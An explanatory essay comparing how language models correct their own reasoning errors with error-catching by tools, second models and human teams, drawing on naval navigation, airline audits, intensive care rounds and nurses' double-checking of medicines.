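# Catching AI reasoning errors: model self-correction compared with tools, redundant agents and human checks

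## What it takes to catch a reasoning error

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use such models to answer questions, write software, prove theorems and run laboratory instruments. For much of this work, the model writes out intermediate steps in ordinary language, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Any of these steps can be wrong, so how far people can rely on the answer depends on how often wrong steps are caught in time, and on whether the model itself, a program that tests its output, a second model or a person catches them.

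### One missing word

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) includes a small example of such an error. PaLM 2, a Google model, had to put four words in alphabetical order: hypochlorite, ponderosa, phone and credulity. It compared first letters and correctly placed credulity first and hypochlorite second. It then compared the second letters of the two p-words and put phone before ponderosa. In its fourth step, it combined these results but left out hypochlorite, giving the order as credulity, phone, ponderosa.

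The model recovered on its own, listing all four words in the right order in its fifth and last step without mentioning that one had been missing. A tool could have caught the slip earlier with a few lines of code that compare the words in each step's ordering with the words in the question. Code that checked only the final answer would have missed the slip, because the answer was right. A second model could read the question and the steps and identify the first wrong step, a task that Tyen and colleagues gave to five models. Human annotators did catch the slip. At least three people with no special expertise read each word-sorting chain until they found a mistake, and they agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were.

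A reasoning error is a wrong step, assumption or inference on the way to an answer or action, even if the answer is right. Detection means noticing that something is wrong, localisation means finding the step where it went wrong, and repair means replacing that step with a correct one. A person or model can easily do one of these without the others. The annotators detected and localised the missing word but didn't repair it, and the model repaired it with no visible sign of having detected it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, detected 81.5% of errors but corrected only 26.8%.

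The source of the information used to make a correction also matters. In self-correction, a model reviews and revises its own output without new outside information. Zhang (2026) calls this "intrinsic" self-correction in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* External feedback is information about correctness from a source other than the model that produced the answer, such as a failed test or a colleague's objection.

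The line between self-correction and external feedback is harder to draw for agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and acting on what they return. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model plus a harness, the software that calls the tools, tracks the state of the work and schedules checks. One agent in *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) was looking for a flight. It selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, typed "SEA" there, recognised the problem one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that. Nobody helped, and Duan and colleagues count this as self-recovery. But the browser returned new information after each action, so by the strict definition the agent had external feedback. The same is probably true of much of the self-correction that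 agents do.

### Why one error in a hundred matters

Suppose each step of a task is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and no mistake is corrected. The chance that all n steps succeed is then 0.99 to the power n. For 100 steps it is about 0.37, so nearly two runs in three contain an error. Wang and colleagues point out that the chance of success falls below 50% at 69 steps.

The same arithmetic shows that a small gain in accuracy per step can let a model finish much longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the task length that a model can finish with probability s as ln s / ln p, where p is its accuracy per step. If p rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the length at which half of all runs succeed grows from 69 steps to 693. That gain of less than one percentage point would be hardly visible on a short test.

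Real models don't meet these assumptions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and then showed them one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, including the larger models. The planted errors did not have this effect on versions of Qwen3 that reasoned at length before each answer. Because the researchers controlled the number of errors, the result is good evidence that earlier mistakes cause later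 ones, though the task was artificial.

Evidence from realistic tasks is harder to interpret. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that agents run a roughly constant risk of failure for every minute the task would take a human. Each agent would then have a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. Ord took the fit to the data as a sign that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) showed that curves of success against task length cannot show how risk changes within a task, because a mixture of easier and harder tasks can produce the same curve whether the risk within each one is constant or rising. In each of four experiments on two openly available models, Zhao also found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first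 steps, which were the same in the short and long versions. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for most of the effect on one model and about half on the other. An accuracy of 99% measured on short tasks may therefore overstate a model's accuracy on long ones.

The third assumption is that nothing corrects a mistake, and checking is meant to change that. Wang and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a simple model of a run that can be clean, contaminated by an error or lost for good. Each clean step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each contaminated step has a 5% chance of turning the error into irreversible failure. With no recovery, about one run in ten has avoided irreversible failure after 100 steps. If each contaminated step also has a 25% chance of recovery, about six in ten have. The numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they show why the recovery rate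 can matter more over a long run than a modest change in how often errors occur.

### What a check does to accuracy

A check looks at right answers as well as wrong ones, and it can damage the right ones. Let A be the share of answers that are right before the check. The check flags a share d of the wrong answers, and repair succeeds for a share r of those. The gain is (1 − A)dr. But the check also flags a share f of the right answers. These are its false alarms, and the attempt to mend them spoils a share b. The loss is Afb. Accuracy after one round of checking is therefore

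A′ = A + (1 − A)dr − Afb

As an example, we can apply a middling check, with d, r and b all at 0.5 and a false-alarm rate f of 0.1, to 2,000 answers from each of two reasoners.

| | Weaker reasoner | Stronger reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the check | 1,600 (0.80) | 1,900 (0.95) |
| Wrong before the check | 400 | 100 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 100 | 25 |
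| Right answers flagged | 160 | 190 |
| Right answers spoiled | 80 | 95 |
| Right after the check | 1,620 (0.81) | 1,830 (0.915) |

The same check raises the weaker reasoner's accuracy slightly but lowers the stronger one's by considerably more. Most of the stronger reasoner's answers are already right, so the check has few errors to fix and many chances to change a right answer to a wrong one.

Gain and loss balance when accuracy, A, equals dr / (dr + fb), which is 0.83 here. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes the same identity with two combined rates, the share of wrong answers that a step corrects (dr above) and the share of right answers that it corrupts (fb). The step raises accuracy only if the correction rate exceeds the corruption rate multiplied by A / (1 − A). That multiplier is 3 at an accuracy of 0.75 and 19 at 0.95. The check in the table corrects 25% of wrong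 answers and corrupts 5% of right ones. To break even with the stronger reasoner, whose accuracy is 0.95, it would have to correct 95% of wrong answers.

Running the check again does not help either. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the two rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy settles at a level that depends only on those rates. That level is the break-even point. With the check above, the weaker reasoner's accuracy rises slowly towards 0.83 and the stronger one's falls to it.

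Whether correction raises a model's accuracy can depend on how accurate the model already is. Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where the first mistake was in each of its chains of reasoning on a puzzle about shuffled objects, then had it redo the work from that point. This corrected about 44% of the wrong answers and made about 7% of the right ones wrong. They calculate that at those rates, a model with 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one with 99% would drop to 92.8%. The size of that drop is uncertain because the 7% is only three chains out of 45. Even when accuracy rises overall, many right answers can be lost. Zhang found that a second pass raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics by 25.5 points but changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones.

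The formula assumes that answers change only after a flag. A model that simply solves the problem again has no separate d and r, so only Reitich's combined rates apply. The rates also depend on the combination of checker, task and instructions. When Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution by another model, Mistral, to each of 500 arithmetic problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 0.838 to 0.674. With the roles reversed, Mistral's accuracy rose from 0.346 to 0.852. A model's f on one job therefore can't be assumed to hold on the next, and a stronger reasoner may well have a lower f.

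### Better reasoners or better arrangements

One side of the debate counts on that last possibility. It expects better models to learn to catch their own errors, and it sees the harm in the table as a temporary problem caused by poor checkers. If the false-alarm rate fell from 10% to about 2.6%, with everything else unchanged, the stronger reasoner in the table would break even, and training may achieve that. An internal check also works where nobody has written a test and no expert is available.

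Models can sometimes correct their own errors. In an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the models that reasoned before answering resisted their own earlier mistakes. Duan and colleagues examined 1,403 agent errors and found that the agents recovered from 725 without outside help, often within a few steps. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) finds gains from self-correction on every benchmark when it pools the models, though the gains were smaller on some hard tests for a model that already answered well. However, *LEAD* (2026) argues that scale improves accuracy on individual steps but does not stop errors from compounding over long tasks. A model that went wrong because of a false belief also still holds that belief when it reviews its work, which makes the error harder to catch.

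The other side holds that reliability is a property of the whole arrangement of people, models and tools. The idea has roots in distributed cognition, an approach that the cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed in the 1990s. Cognitive science had mostly studied thinking in individuals, but Hutchins took as his unit of study a group of people working with their instruments on a shared task. Hutchins (1995) traces his book *Cognition in the Wild* to a day in November 1980 on the navigation bridge of a US Navy ship. On such a bridge, some crew members sight landmarks, others record the bearings, and another plots them as lines on a chart, so no one person computes the ship's position alone.

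Hutchins separates the cognitive properties of an individual from those of a system. A team can produce sound results even if its members often make mistakes, as the navigation teams did. Careful people may still fail as a team if no one's work overlaps with anyone else's. Some philosophers object that this approach credits organisations with a kind of agency, but the claim about reliability depends only on the observation that a participant with different information may notice a mistake that another cannot see.

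*From Consumption to Reflection* (2026) applies the idea to language models and argues that stable reasoning depends on how person and model coordinate, not on either alone. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. In three X-ray experiments run by a scientist and a team of agents, it found that 59–68% of error corrections involved more than one participant. The drawback is that every extra checker takes time and raises its own false alarms, and one that shares the first checker's blind spots adds little benefit.

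The two positions can be combined, and they affect different parts of the formula. Better models raise A and may lower f. A well-chosen outside check adds new information, which can raise d, and some such checks hardly ever flag a right answer. If f is zero and the other rates stay the same, the stronger reasoner's accuracy rises from 0.95 to 0.9625 instead of falling to 0.915. Duan and colleagues propose a similar division of labour. Their method predicts, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover unaided. The agent carries on if the method predicts recovery, and otherwise the prediction is a signal to intervene. On their data, the method predicted recovery about 9% better, in relative terms, than the strongest alternative they tried.

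## How ship, cockpit and hospital teams catch mistakes

Much of the case for relying on a whole system of people and tools comes from observations of human teams at work. Seifert and Hutchins reported in *Learning from Error* (1988) that navigation teams on large naval ships made many errors but removed nearly all of them before they reached the finished result.

Whenever a naval ship is under way, its crew plot where it has been and where it is heading. One person can usually do this, but the computation may require a team near a harbour or anywhere else with little room to manoeuvre. Seifert and Hutchins watched both arrangements on several ships during real operations. They took notes throughout, made long audio recordings on two ships and recorded sound and video on another. Hutchins also had many years of experience in ocean navigation, which must have helped him recognise mistakes.

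Every team the researchers watched did its job satisfactorily, and someone who saw only the final output would not have suspected many errors. Watching closely, the researchers found "surprisingly high rates of error", but the teams detected and corrected "virtually all" of the errors. The report gives no counts to support either phrase, so both rest on the judgement of the two researchers, one of them an experienced navigator.

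Tiredness and distraction explain some of the errors, but Seifert and Hutchins also point to a more basic cause: novices replace the experienced people who leave a team. A school can teach novices the separate skills, but they generally learn to work together only by doing it. A navigation team therefore has to train them while it steers a real ship, and they make mistakes as they learn.

### Four conditions for noticing an error

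Seifert and Hutchins say that detecting an error depends on four things. One is access, which means that a person must perceive the error or some sign of it. When a crew member works where others can see and hear, any of them may notice a slip.

To catch a mistake, a person also needs to know the task, or at least have an expectation about the result. In one case, a ship lay directly west of the harbour entrance at noon, and someone asked a novice how far west it should go to be back at 1600. The novice marked off four hours' travel from the harbour entrance. A more experienced quartermaster objected that a ship due back at 1600 could not keep going west until it reached that point. If the ship was one hour out at noon, it would reach the mark at 1500 and need another four hours to return. The right method is to subtract the hour needed to return from the noon position, then spend half of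 the remaining three hours going west. The quartermaster did not need this calculation to see that the novice's answer was impossible.

Catching mistakes takes attention as well as knowledge of the task. Crew members caught many of the errors because they watched those around them and seemed to feel responsible for any work they could help with. Seifert and Hutchins expected heavy workloads to be doubly harmful, because stress may cause more errors and leave people less time to monitor one another.

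The last condition is that team members see the same information from different perspectives. The crew member who takes a bearing, the direction of a landmark from the ship, may treat it as three digits read off a scale. The plotter has to draw it as a line on the chart, and so can notice that it points the wrong way even when the number looks normal.

A language model that rereads its own chain of thought has access to every written step, but it often lacks a fresh perspective.

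### Why navigators draw a third line

The plotter's routine includes an error check. An observer finds a landmark through a telescopic sight and reports its bearing. The plotter then draws a line on the chart through that landmark, along the reported direction. If the bearing is right, the ship is somewhere on the line. A bearing to a second landmark gives a second line, and the ship is where the two cross.

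Two bearing lines are enough to give a ship's position, but they don't reveal a mistake, because if one bearing is wrong, the lines still cross, but in the wrong place. Navigators therefore take a third bearing. With perfect measurements, all three lines would meet at a point. In practice they form a small triangle, and an error in any one bearing makes the triangle larger.

If a landmark is two nautical miles away and the observer misreads its bearing by 10 degrees, the plotted line misses the ship's true position by 2 × sin 10°, or about 0.35 nautical miles (roughly 640 metres). A plotter can hardly overlook an error that large in a narrow channel. An error of one degree moves the line by only about 65 metres and may pass for ordinary imprecision. The plotter has to decide how large a triangle to accept, and a stricter limit catches more errors but raises more false alarms.

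A large triangle lets the plotter detect an error but not localise it to a particular bearing. To identify the faulty bearing, the plotter needs more information, such as a repeated sighting.

### Who can find the cause

Navigation teams had an advantage in tracing errors to their source, apparently an unplanned one. Novices start with the simplest jobs, gathering data, and later move on to processing it, so their careers follow the path that the information takes. The person who receives a bearing has usually taken bearings before and knows how they go wrong.

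That experience helps because diagnosing an error often means reconstructing someone else's reasoning. In the harbour example, an expert might recognise that the novice had begun by solving a more familiar problem, the ship's distance from some location, and had not seen how to connect it to the question. Explaining this would teach the novice more than giving only the right answer. Seifert and Hutchins also heard corrections that amounted to a complaint or an order to do better. The person who notices an error usually has other work to do and may not have time to explain.

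Some ships added an evaluator, a qualified navigator who monitored the work and the result but did none of the computing. The evaluator could compare the computed position with the physical world outside, which might not otherwise happen reliably. Seifert and Hutchins see the same principle in the roles of a ship's captain and the senior captain in an airline cockpit. In a conference paper, Seifert and Hutchins (1989) add that such monitors provide "external validation" of the process they watch.

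When a skilled navigator serves as evaluator, the team loses their help with the computation, which might have prevented some errors. On one ship, the separate evaluation also meant that errors were often found much later than if someone had checked each stage as it happened.

The other safeguards have drawbacks too. Crew members who can see and hear one another catch more errors but are more easily distracted. For several people to understand the same job, the navy has to train them all in it. Seifert and Hutchins also suggested giving bearing observers a 360-degree display, so that they would think about directions and notice implausible readings. But an observer who knows what the reading ought to be may be more inclined to see it, and the plotter would lose a colleague with a different perspective. Seifert and Hutchins knew of no way to quantify any of these trade-offs.

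### Watching airline crews

Airlines later began collecting such observations on a much larger scale. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, or LOSA, a trained observer sits in the cockpit jump seat during a scheduled flight. The observer records the crew's errors, threats such as bad weather, and how the crew manages both. By 2003, observers had flown on more than 2,200 flights, according to *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* by Klinect, Murray and colleagues.

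The designers worried most that pilots would "fake good performance" in front of an observer, so observers record no names, dates or flight numbers, and a crew can refuse to take part. The airline and the pilots' association normally sign an agreement that nobody will use the data for discipline. Most observers are pilots from the same airline. After the flights, an analyst and three to five airline representatives check the records and remove observers' mistakes, such as an "error" recorded when a crew omitted a callout that no written procedure required.

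In one published set of LOSA results, crews failed to detect around half of their errors. That is far from "virtually all", but it doesn't show that ships' navigators check better than pilots. LOSA compares what crews do with the airline's procedures, so a skipped callout may count as an error even if nothing later depends on it. But a wrong bearing soon appears as a line on the plotter's chart. People are more likely to notice an error when someone has to use the result in the next step.

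Counting errors alone can also give a false picture of safety. Amalberti and colleagues found that flight crews made fewer errors in demanding conditions, such as changing weather, than when their workload was low. But the crews also detected and recovered from a smaller share of those errors, and incidents became more frequent. Cohen and Patel (2014) recount the researchers' explanation in *A Framework for Understanding Error and Complexity in Critical Care*: crews concentrated on the task and had little attention left for checking. The findings support Seifert and Hutchins's expectation that heavy workloads make errors harder to detect, but not their expectation that crews would make more of them.

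### Experts who err and recover

Kubose, Patel and Jordan studied who catches errors in a cardiothoracic intensive care unit by following one expert, one resident (a doctor in specialist training) and one medical student for a total of ten hours. The expert detected 18 errors and recovered from 15, the resident detected 13 and recovered from eight, and the student detected eight and recovered from two. The expert also made the most errors. With only one person at each level, differences between the individuals or in the work they were doing could explain much of the pattern.

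The researchers also analysed four patient handovers and six team discussions on ward rounds in the same unit. The handovers averaged 10.5 errors, and staff recovered from 7.25 of them, mostly without a colleague's help. The rounds averaged 5.6 errors and 5.25 recoveries, all through interaction between team members. This fits the idea that discussion helps people catch errors, but experts were present on the rounds, and the two kinds of meeting differed in length and purpose.

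Fieldwork like this cannot show whether one doctor would have caught an error that another missed, because no two errors arise in the same circumstances. To make that comparison, Patel, Cohen and colleagues planted errors in written cases (*Recovery at the edge of error*, 2011). Their 25 participants, at hospitals in Phoenix and St Louis, were 12 residents and 13 attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents. Without being told to look for errors, each participant read two cases while thinking aloud, then summarised and evaluated them from memory and notes.

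Some of the planted errors could have killed a patient. In one case, the patient's symptoms suggested acute diverticulitis, an inflammation of pouches in the wall of the colon, and the doctors in the story performed a colonoscopy, which can perforate the weakened wall. To spot this error, a reader had to infer the likely diagnosis and know that it ruled out the procedure. Individual doctors identified fewer than half of the planted errors. The attendings were better at catching errors that required combining several facts, and they immediately corrected the errors they detected. The residents were slower to correct errors and mostly caught procedural ones.

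Lack of knowledge may not fully explain the misses. In a later experiment with cases in a virtual ward, detection was again poor, but it improved when the researchers warned participants that errors were present. The warning came before the second case, so practice may account for some of the gain. Cohen and Patel also describe an experiment in which whole teams discussed planted errors after a round. The teams caught more errors than individuals had, but the comparison is loose because the cases differed. The teams also made new errors during their discussions, some of which nobody caught.

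Teams on real hospital rounds corrected 153 of 237 errors, or about 65%, a result between the extremes. In *Error Recovery in the Wilderness of ICU*, Patel, Shine and Almoosa (2014) analysed nine hours of recordings from three morning rounds in a medical intensive care unit in Texas, covering 34 patients. They divided the transcripts into short units of speech and marked each one that contained an error or a correction. An attending physician from outside the team helped identify errors.

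| Who made the error | Errors | Corrected | Unresolved | Share unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attending physicians | 74 | 41 | 33 | 45% |
| Residents | 75 | 54 | 21 | 28% |
| Fellows (in further specialist training) | 25 | 19 | 6 | 24% |
| Students | 27 | 20 | 7 | 26% |
| Other clinicians | 36 | 19 | 17 | 47% |
| All | 237 | 153 | 84 | 35% |

The attendings made nearly as many errors as the residents but spoke far more, so about 6% of what they said contained an error, compared with 12% for the residents. The attendings made just over half of all the corrections, even though each round had only one attending.

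The last column of the table shows that the attendings' own errors went unresolved more often than those of the residents, fellows or students, which suggests a weakness in relying on the most experienced person. This may be because nobody on a ward round outranks the attending, whereas on a ship the people who receive data can correct those who supply it. The evidence for this explanation is thin. The study included only two attendings, and the researchers counted unsettled doubts as unresolved errors, including one attending's uncertainty about whether a patient's kidneys were recovering.

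The broad definition also affects the headline figure of 65%, because about 77% of the errors involved lost information, such as an omitted detail or an unanswered question. Only the rest, wrong interpretations and faulty decisions, were reasoning errors in the sense used here. The figure therefore mainly measures how well the teams recovered missing facts.

### When colleagues pass errors on

A team can also cause errors that its members might not have made alone. For *Dropping the baton* (2025), Ng, Wong and colleagues held seven focus groups with 25 emergency physicians at three hospitals in Singapore. Some participants said that working in teams protected them from bias, but they also described several ways this protection failed.

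One problem was trust in a colleague's judgment. A patient began shouting and made little sense, but three senior doctors ignored him for an hour because one of them had already seen him and thought he did not look too bad. He turned out to have had a seizure complicated by a broken neck. All three could hear him and presumably knew how to investigate, but they didn't pay attention because one doctor's earlier impression seemed to have settled the matter.

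After a handover, the next doctor could start from a diagnosis without the facts that might have cast doubt on it. Participants felt that it was "nice" to pass on a tidy summary with a clear diagnosis, and this encouraged them to play down details that did not fit. In a summary, they also had to record slight discomfort as either pain or no pain. One participant asked how to report a patient with no chest pain but a little discomfort, "maybe a 0.5 out of 10".

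In another case, an emergency physician did notice the problem. The patient had a weak limb, which suggested a stroke, but also neck pain. The physician said repeatedly that these were strange symptoms for a stroke. The neurologist still pressed for a clot-dissolving drug, and the patient received it. Days later, doctors found bleeding near the patient's spinal cord, which the drug had made worse.

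Seifert and Hutchins's four conditions explain how people notice an error, but noticing helps little if they stay silent or others overrule them. One participant said that no junior would dare tell a senior doctor that they were unclear. Another made a point of asking juniors for their opinions, since they had seen the patient first-hand and might have noticed something useful.

These are doctors' recollections, and people who know how a case ended may find its warning signs more obvious than they were at the time. The focus groups can show how errors pass between colleagues, but not how often that happens or how often a colleague prevents an error.

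### What observers miss

These field studies all leave out errors that neither the team nor the observer noticed. "Virtually all" on the navy ships therefore refers only to errors that somebody noticed, and the true share must be lower if any escaped everyone. Expert observers and an outside physician who studies the transcripts reduce this problem, but experts trained in the same profession as the team may miss the same errors.

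Official reports miss even more. In a study of a psychiatric emergency department, physicians who reviewed recorded discussions judged that ten incidents could have had dangerous consequences, but staff had formally reported only one. Experiments with planted errors avoid this problem because the experimenter knows how many there are. This may help explain why detection looked worst in those experiments, although doctors who read a case alone on paper also lack the colleagues, instruments and patient that might alert them on a ward.

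The other limitation is the lack of a comparison group. Seifert and Hutchins explained how an evaluator or a third bearing exposes errors, but they did not compare similar teams with and without them. Between audits in 1996 and 2000, Continental Airlines trained all its pilots in error management and made other major changes. Klinect and colleagues report that landing approaches that failed to meet the airline's criteria for a stable descent fell by 70% between the two audits. Without similar crews who had not gone through the changes, nobody can tell how much of that improvement came from the training. To measure what a check adds, researchers have to compare the same work with and without it, as some have done with the double-checking of medication.

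## When a second person's check adds nothing

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify certain medicines before a patient receives them. If each nurse misses a third of errors, and their misses are unrelated, only one error in nine should get past both. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) reports that American hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering in the 1960s, and that it spread around the world before anyone had tested on real wards whether it reduced errors.

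### One dose, two kinds of check

Suppose a doctor prescribes 2 mg of morphine for a child, and the vial contains 10 mg per millilitre. The right volume is 0.2 ml, but the nurse misplaces the decimal point and draws up 2 ml, ten times too much. The nurse asks a colleague, "Can you check this? Two milligrams of morphine, so 2 ml." The colleague sees 2 ml in the syringe and agrees. This is a primed check, because the colleague heard the expected result before looking. It confirms only that the syringe holds the 2 ml the nurse intended to draw up.

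In an independent check, the first nurse hands over the prescription, vial and syringe without mentioning a volume. The colleague divides 2 by 10, gets 0.2 ml and only then looks at the syringe. It holds a different volume, so the nurses have to find out why.

How a nurse phrases the request can determine whether a second check is independent. In *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and colleagues, 2026), a surveyed medication safety officer contrasted "can you check this morphine?", which tells the checker what to expect, with "what is this?". Of the 82 English hospital policies analysed, 63% required independence, but only 26% explained how to do a double-check or why independence mattered. A language model that reviews another model's work can be primed in the same way if it reads the answer before the evidence.

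### What observers saw on nine wards

Westbrook's team studied the double-checking of medicines at a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016. Trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The hospital required independent double-checks for most medicines, and its policy set out the steps in detail. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked compared the observers' records with the patients' charts.

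| | Double-check required | Double-check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses with a complete double-check | 3,332 | 416 |
| Doses with an independent double-check | 36 | 7 |
| Errors per 100 doses, double-checked | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, not double-checked | 71 | 37 |

The error rates are high partly because the team counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except for timing.

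Nurses carried out more than 93% of the required double-checks, but only 1% of the doses that needed an independent check received one. Among doses that required a double-check, the number and potential severity of errors did not differ significantly between those with and without a complete one. A modest benefit is still possible, because after adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, with a margin of uncertainty from 35% lower to 21% higher. The comparison group had only 231 doses, some of which had received part of a double-check.

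The result applies only to primed checks, in which the first nurse revealed at least one detail to the second. There were too few independent checks to assess, and the team could not tell whether more priming did more harm.

Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses, not counting the time spent finding that nurse. The team estimated that checks across the whole hospital took about 133 nurse-hours a day.

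By contrast, when nurses chose to double-check, the odds of an error were 29% lower, and the errors that did occur tended to be less serious. Nearly all of these checks were primed too, so priming alone may not make a check useless. A nurse who asks for help because of a specific doubt may direct the colleague's attention to the right place.

But the nurses decided which doses to double-check, so those doses may have differed from the rest. Nurses were more likely to ask for an optional check when they were not multitasking, and they may have made fewer errors then anyway. The team adjusted for multitasking and other recorded differences, but could not adjust for a nurse's general carefulness. The bias could also run the other way, because nurses may ask for checks on the doses most likely to go wrong. Only an experiment that assigned checks at random could rule out these biases.

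### A dispute over thirteen studies

Earlier research also doesn't settle whether double-checking reduces medication errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good. One, in a Finnish hospital, linked double-checking to fewer errors. The reviewers interpreted another, a simulation, as showing no significant association. The third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. No study measured harm to patients.

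The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* (2019). It argued that weak studies are a poor reason to abandon a safeguard, especially since only three of the 13 studies reported whether the checks were independent. If nurses rarely do the check properly, a disappointing result may reflect poor execution rather than a flaw in the idea. ISMP also pointed out that most of the studies covered double-checks for all kinds of medicines, while it recommends them only for a few drugs that can cause severe harm.

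ISMP and the reviewers disagreed even about the simulation, in which 33% of nurse pairs assigned to double-check noticed a planted dose error, compared with 9% of those assigned to single-check. All the double-checking pairs noticed a wrong drug, compared with 54% of the others. ISMP counted this as a success for double-checking. But only 43 pairs took part, and the estimate for the dose error was too imprecise to rule out a slight disadvantage from double-checking. The double-checking pairs also handled insulin, while the others handled midazolam, a sedative, so greater wariness about insulin may explain some of the difference.

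ISMP went further and said that all seven studies that tested for an effect found fewer errors with double-checks. This looks too generous given the details that Koyama and colleagues report. In a study of 12 rural hospitals, nine of ten errors reached the patient despite a double-check, compared with 16 of 23 with a single check. In the largest trial, on geriatric wards, the error rate fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses with double-checks, or about one fewer error for every 1,160 doses. However, the trial relied partly on staff to report their own errors, which misses many of them.

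### What nurses leave out of the check

ISMP's point about poor execution has good support. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip or shorten double-checks and what might help. Nurses described interruptions, crowded medication rooms, heavy workloads and difficulty finding a second nurse. They also judged the risk themselves, checking less when they knew the drug or trusted their colleagues. Reminders, training and barcode systems improved compliance in some studies, but the evaluations were few and inconsistent.

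At one British children's hospital, nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but independently checked the dose calculation in fewer than a third of cases. A second person's thinking could add most at the calculation step, because someone who only compares labels may miss the error.

In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025) asked 86 pairs of hospital staff to prepare and give morphine to a mannequin during a simulation in Lausanne, in a room with hidden errors and hazards. The researchers scored each pair's double-check on seven items: patient, drug, dose, route, time, use of the original prescription and drug, and speaking aloud. The median pair completed one of the seven. About 48% of pairs checked the dose, 24% the patient's identity, 12% the time and 9% the route.

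Few pairs double-checked the route, but 93% still gave the drug by mouth as prescribed. However, 40% failed to notice that the name and date of birth on the wristband did not match the record, and 45% missed a documented opioid allergy. A signature for a completed double-check would not show any of these gaps.

### Failing to notice, speak up or correct

Even a complete check can fail because of how the checkers affect each other. In a 1999 taxonomy of team errors, Kunihide Sasou and the psychologist James Reason identified three points where colleagues can fail to stop a mistake: they may not detect it, may not point it out, or may not get it corrected.

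Two people can miss an error even when both check the step that contains it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have stopped at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong and passed it.

One reason a second check can add nothing is that people put less effort into a task when they share it, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated system alone or with a partner. Those with a partner each found about 25% fewer failures, and the two together did no better than one person working alone. Giving people feedback on their individual performance restored the benefit of having two.

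In diffusion of responsibility, a closely related effect, each person feels less answerable for the result because someone else is answerable too. One safety officer in the English survey worried that each checker relied more on the other's check than on their own. Halligan and colleagues also cite research in which nurses found double-checks reassuring because responsibility was shared. That reassurance may be good for nurses, but it could also make them less vigilant.

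Two people who both work hard can still miss the same error if they share an assumption. Koyama and colleagues distinguish errors that start with one person, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors with an outside cause, such as an illegible prescription. A second person is unlikely to repeat the slip, but may well misread the same handwriting. *Collective Failure* (Bell and Kozlowski, 2011) describes how NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after navigators working in metric units received thruster data in English units. A second navigator who repeated the calculation with the same data and assumption would have reached the same wrong answer. Language models that learned from similar text can also share errors.

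A second person's check also adds nothing if that person notices an error but doesn't act on it. In March 2000, Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 came in too fast and too steeply at Burbank, California, and ran off the end of the runway. Both pilots knew the approach was wrong, but the first officer said nothing, believing the captain was already correcting it. The problem seems to be common. Bell and Kozlowski cite an analysis of 300 aviation incident reports. When the captain was at the controls, first officers attempted a correction only 30% of the time.

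Seniority can also prevent a correction after someone has spoken up. In the insulin and midazolam simulation, some less experienced nurses suspected an error, but a more experienced partner talked them out of acting on it. Those teams would have been safer if the less experienced nurse had followed their own judgement. Seniority was also an obstacle for the emergency physician who doubted a stroke diagnosis.

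Each failure needs a different remedy. Withholding the expected answer may help a checker detect an arithmetic slip, but it won't make a junior nurse challenge a senior one.

### When the checks really are independent

Westbrook's team later tested ISMP's argument that properly independent checks would do better. In a randomised simulation trial, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs to give medicines with planted errors. Every pair used both single-checking and independent double-checking, in random order. Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors with single checks and 77.7% with independent double-checks.

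This supports ISMP's view that independent checks can help, but the gain was only about half of that expected from two equally alert nurses whose misses were unrelated. If each nurse misses 33.7% of errors, both should miss about 11% (0.337²), so the pair should catch about 89%. Part of the shortfall is probably because some errors are harder for everyone to see. Social loafing probably explains some of the rest, since nurses in the study detected fewer errors as the first checker in a pair than when checking alone.

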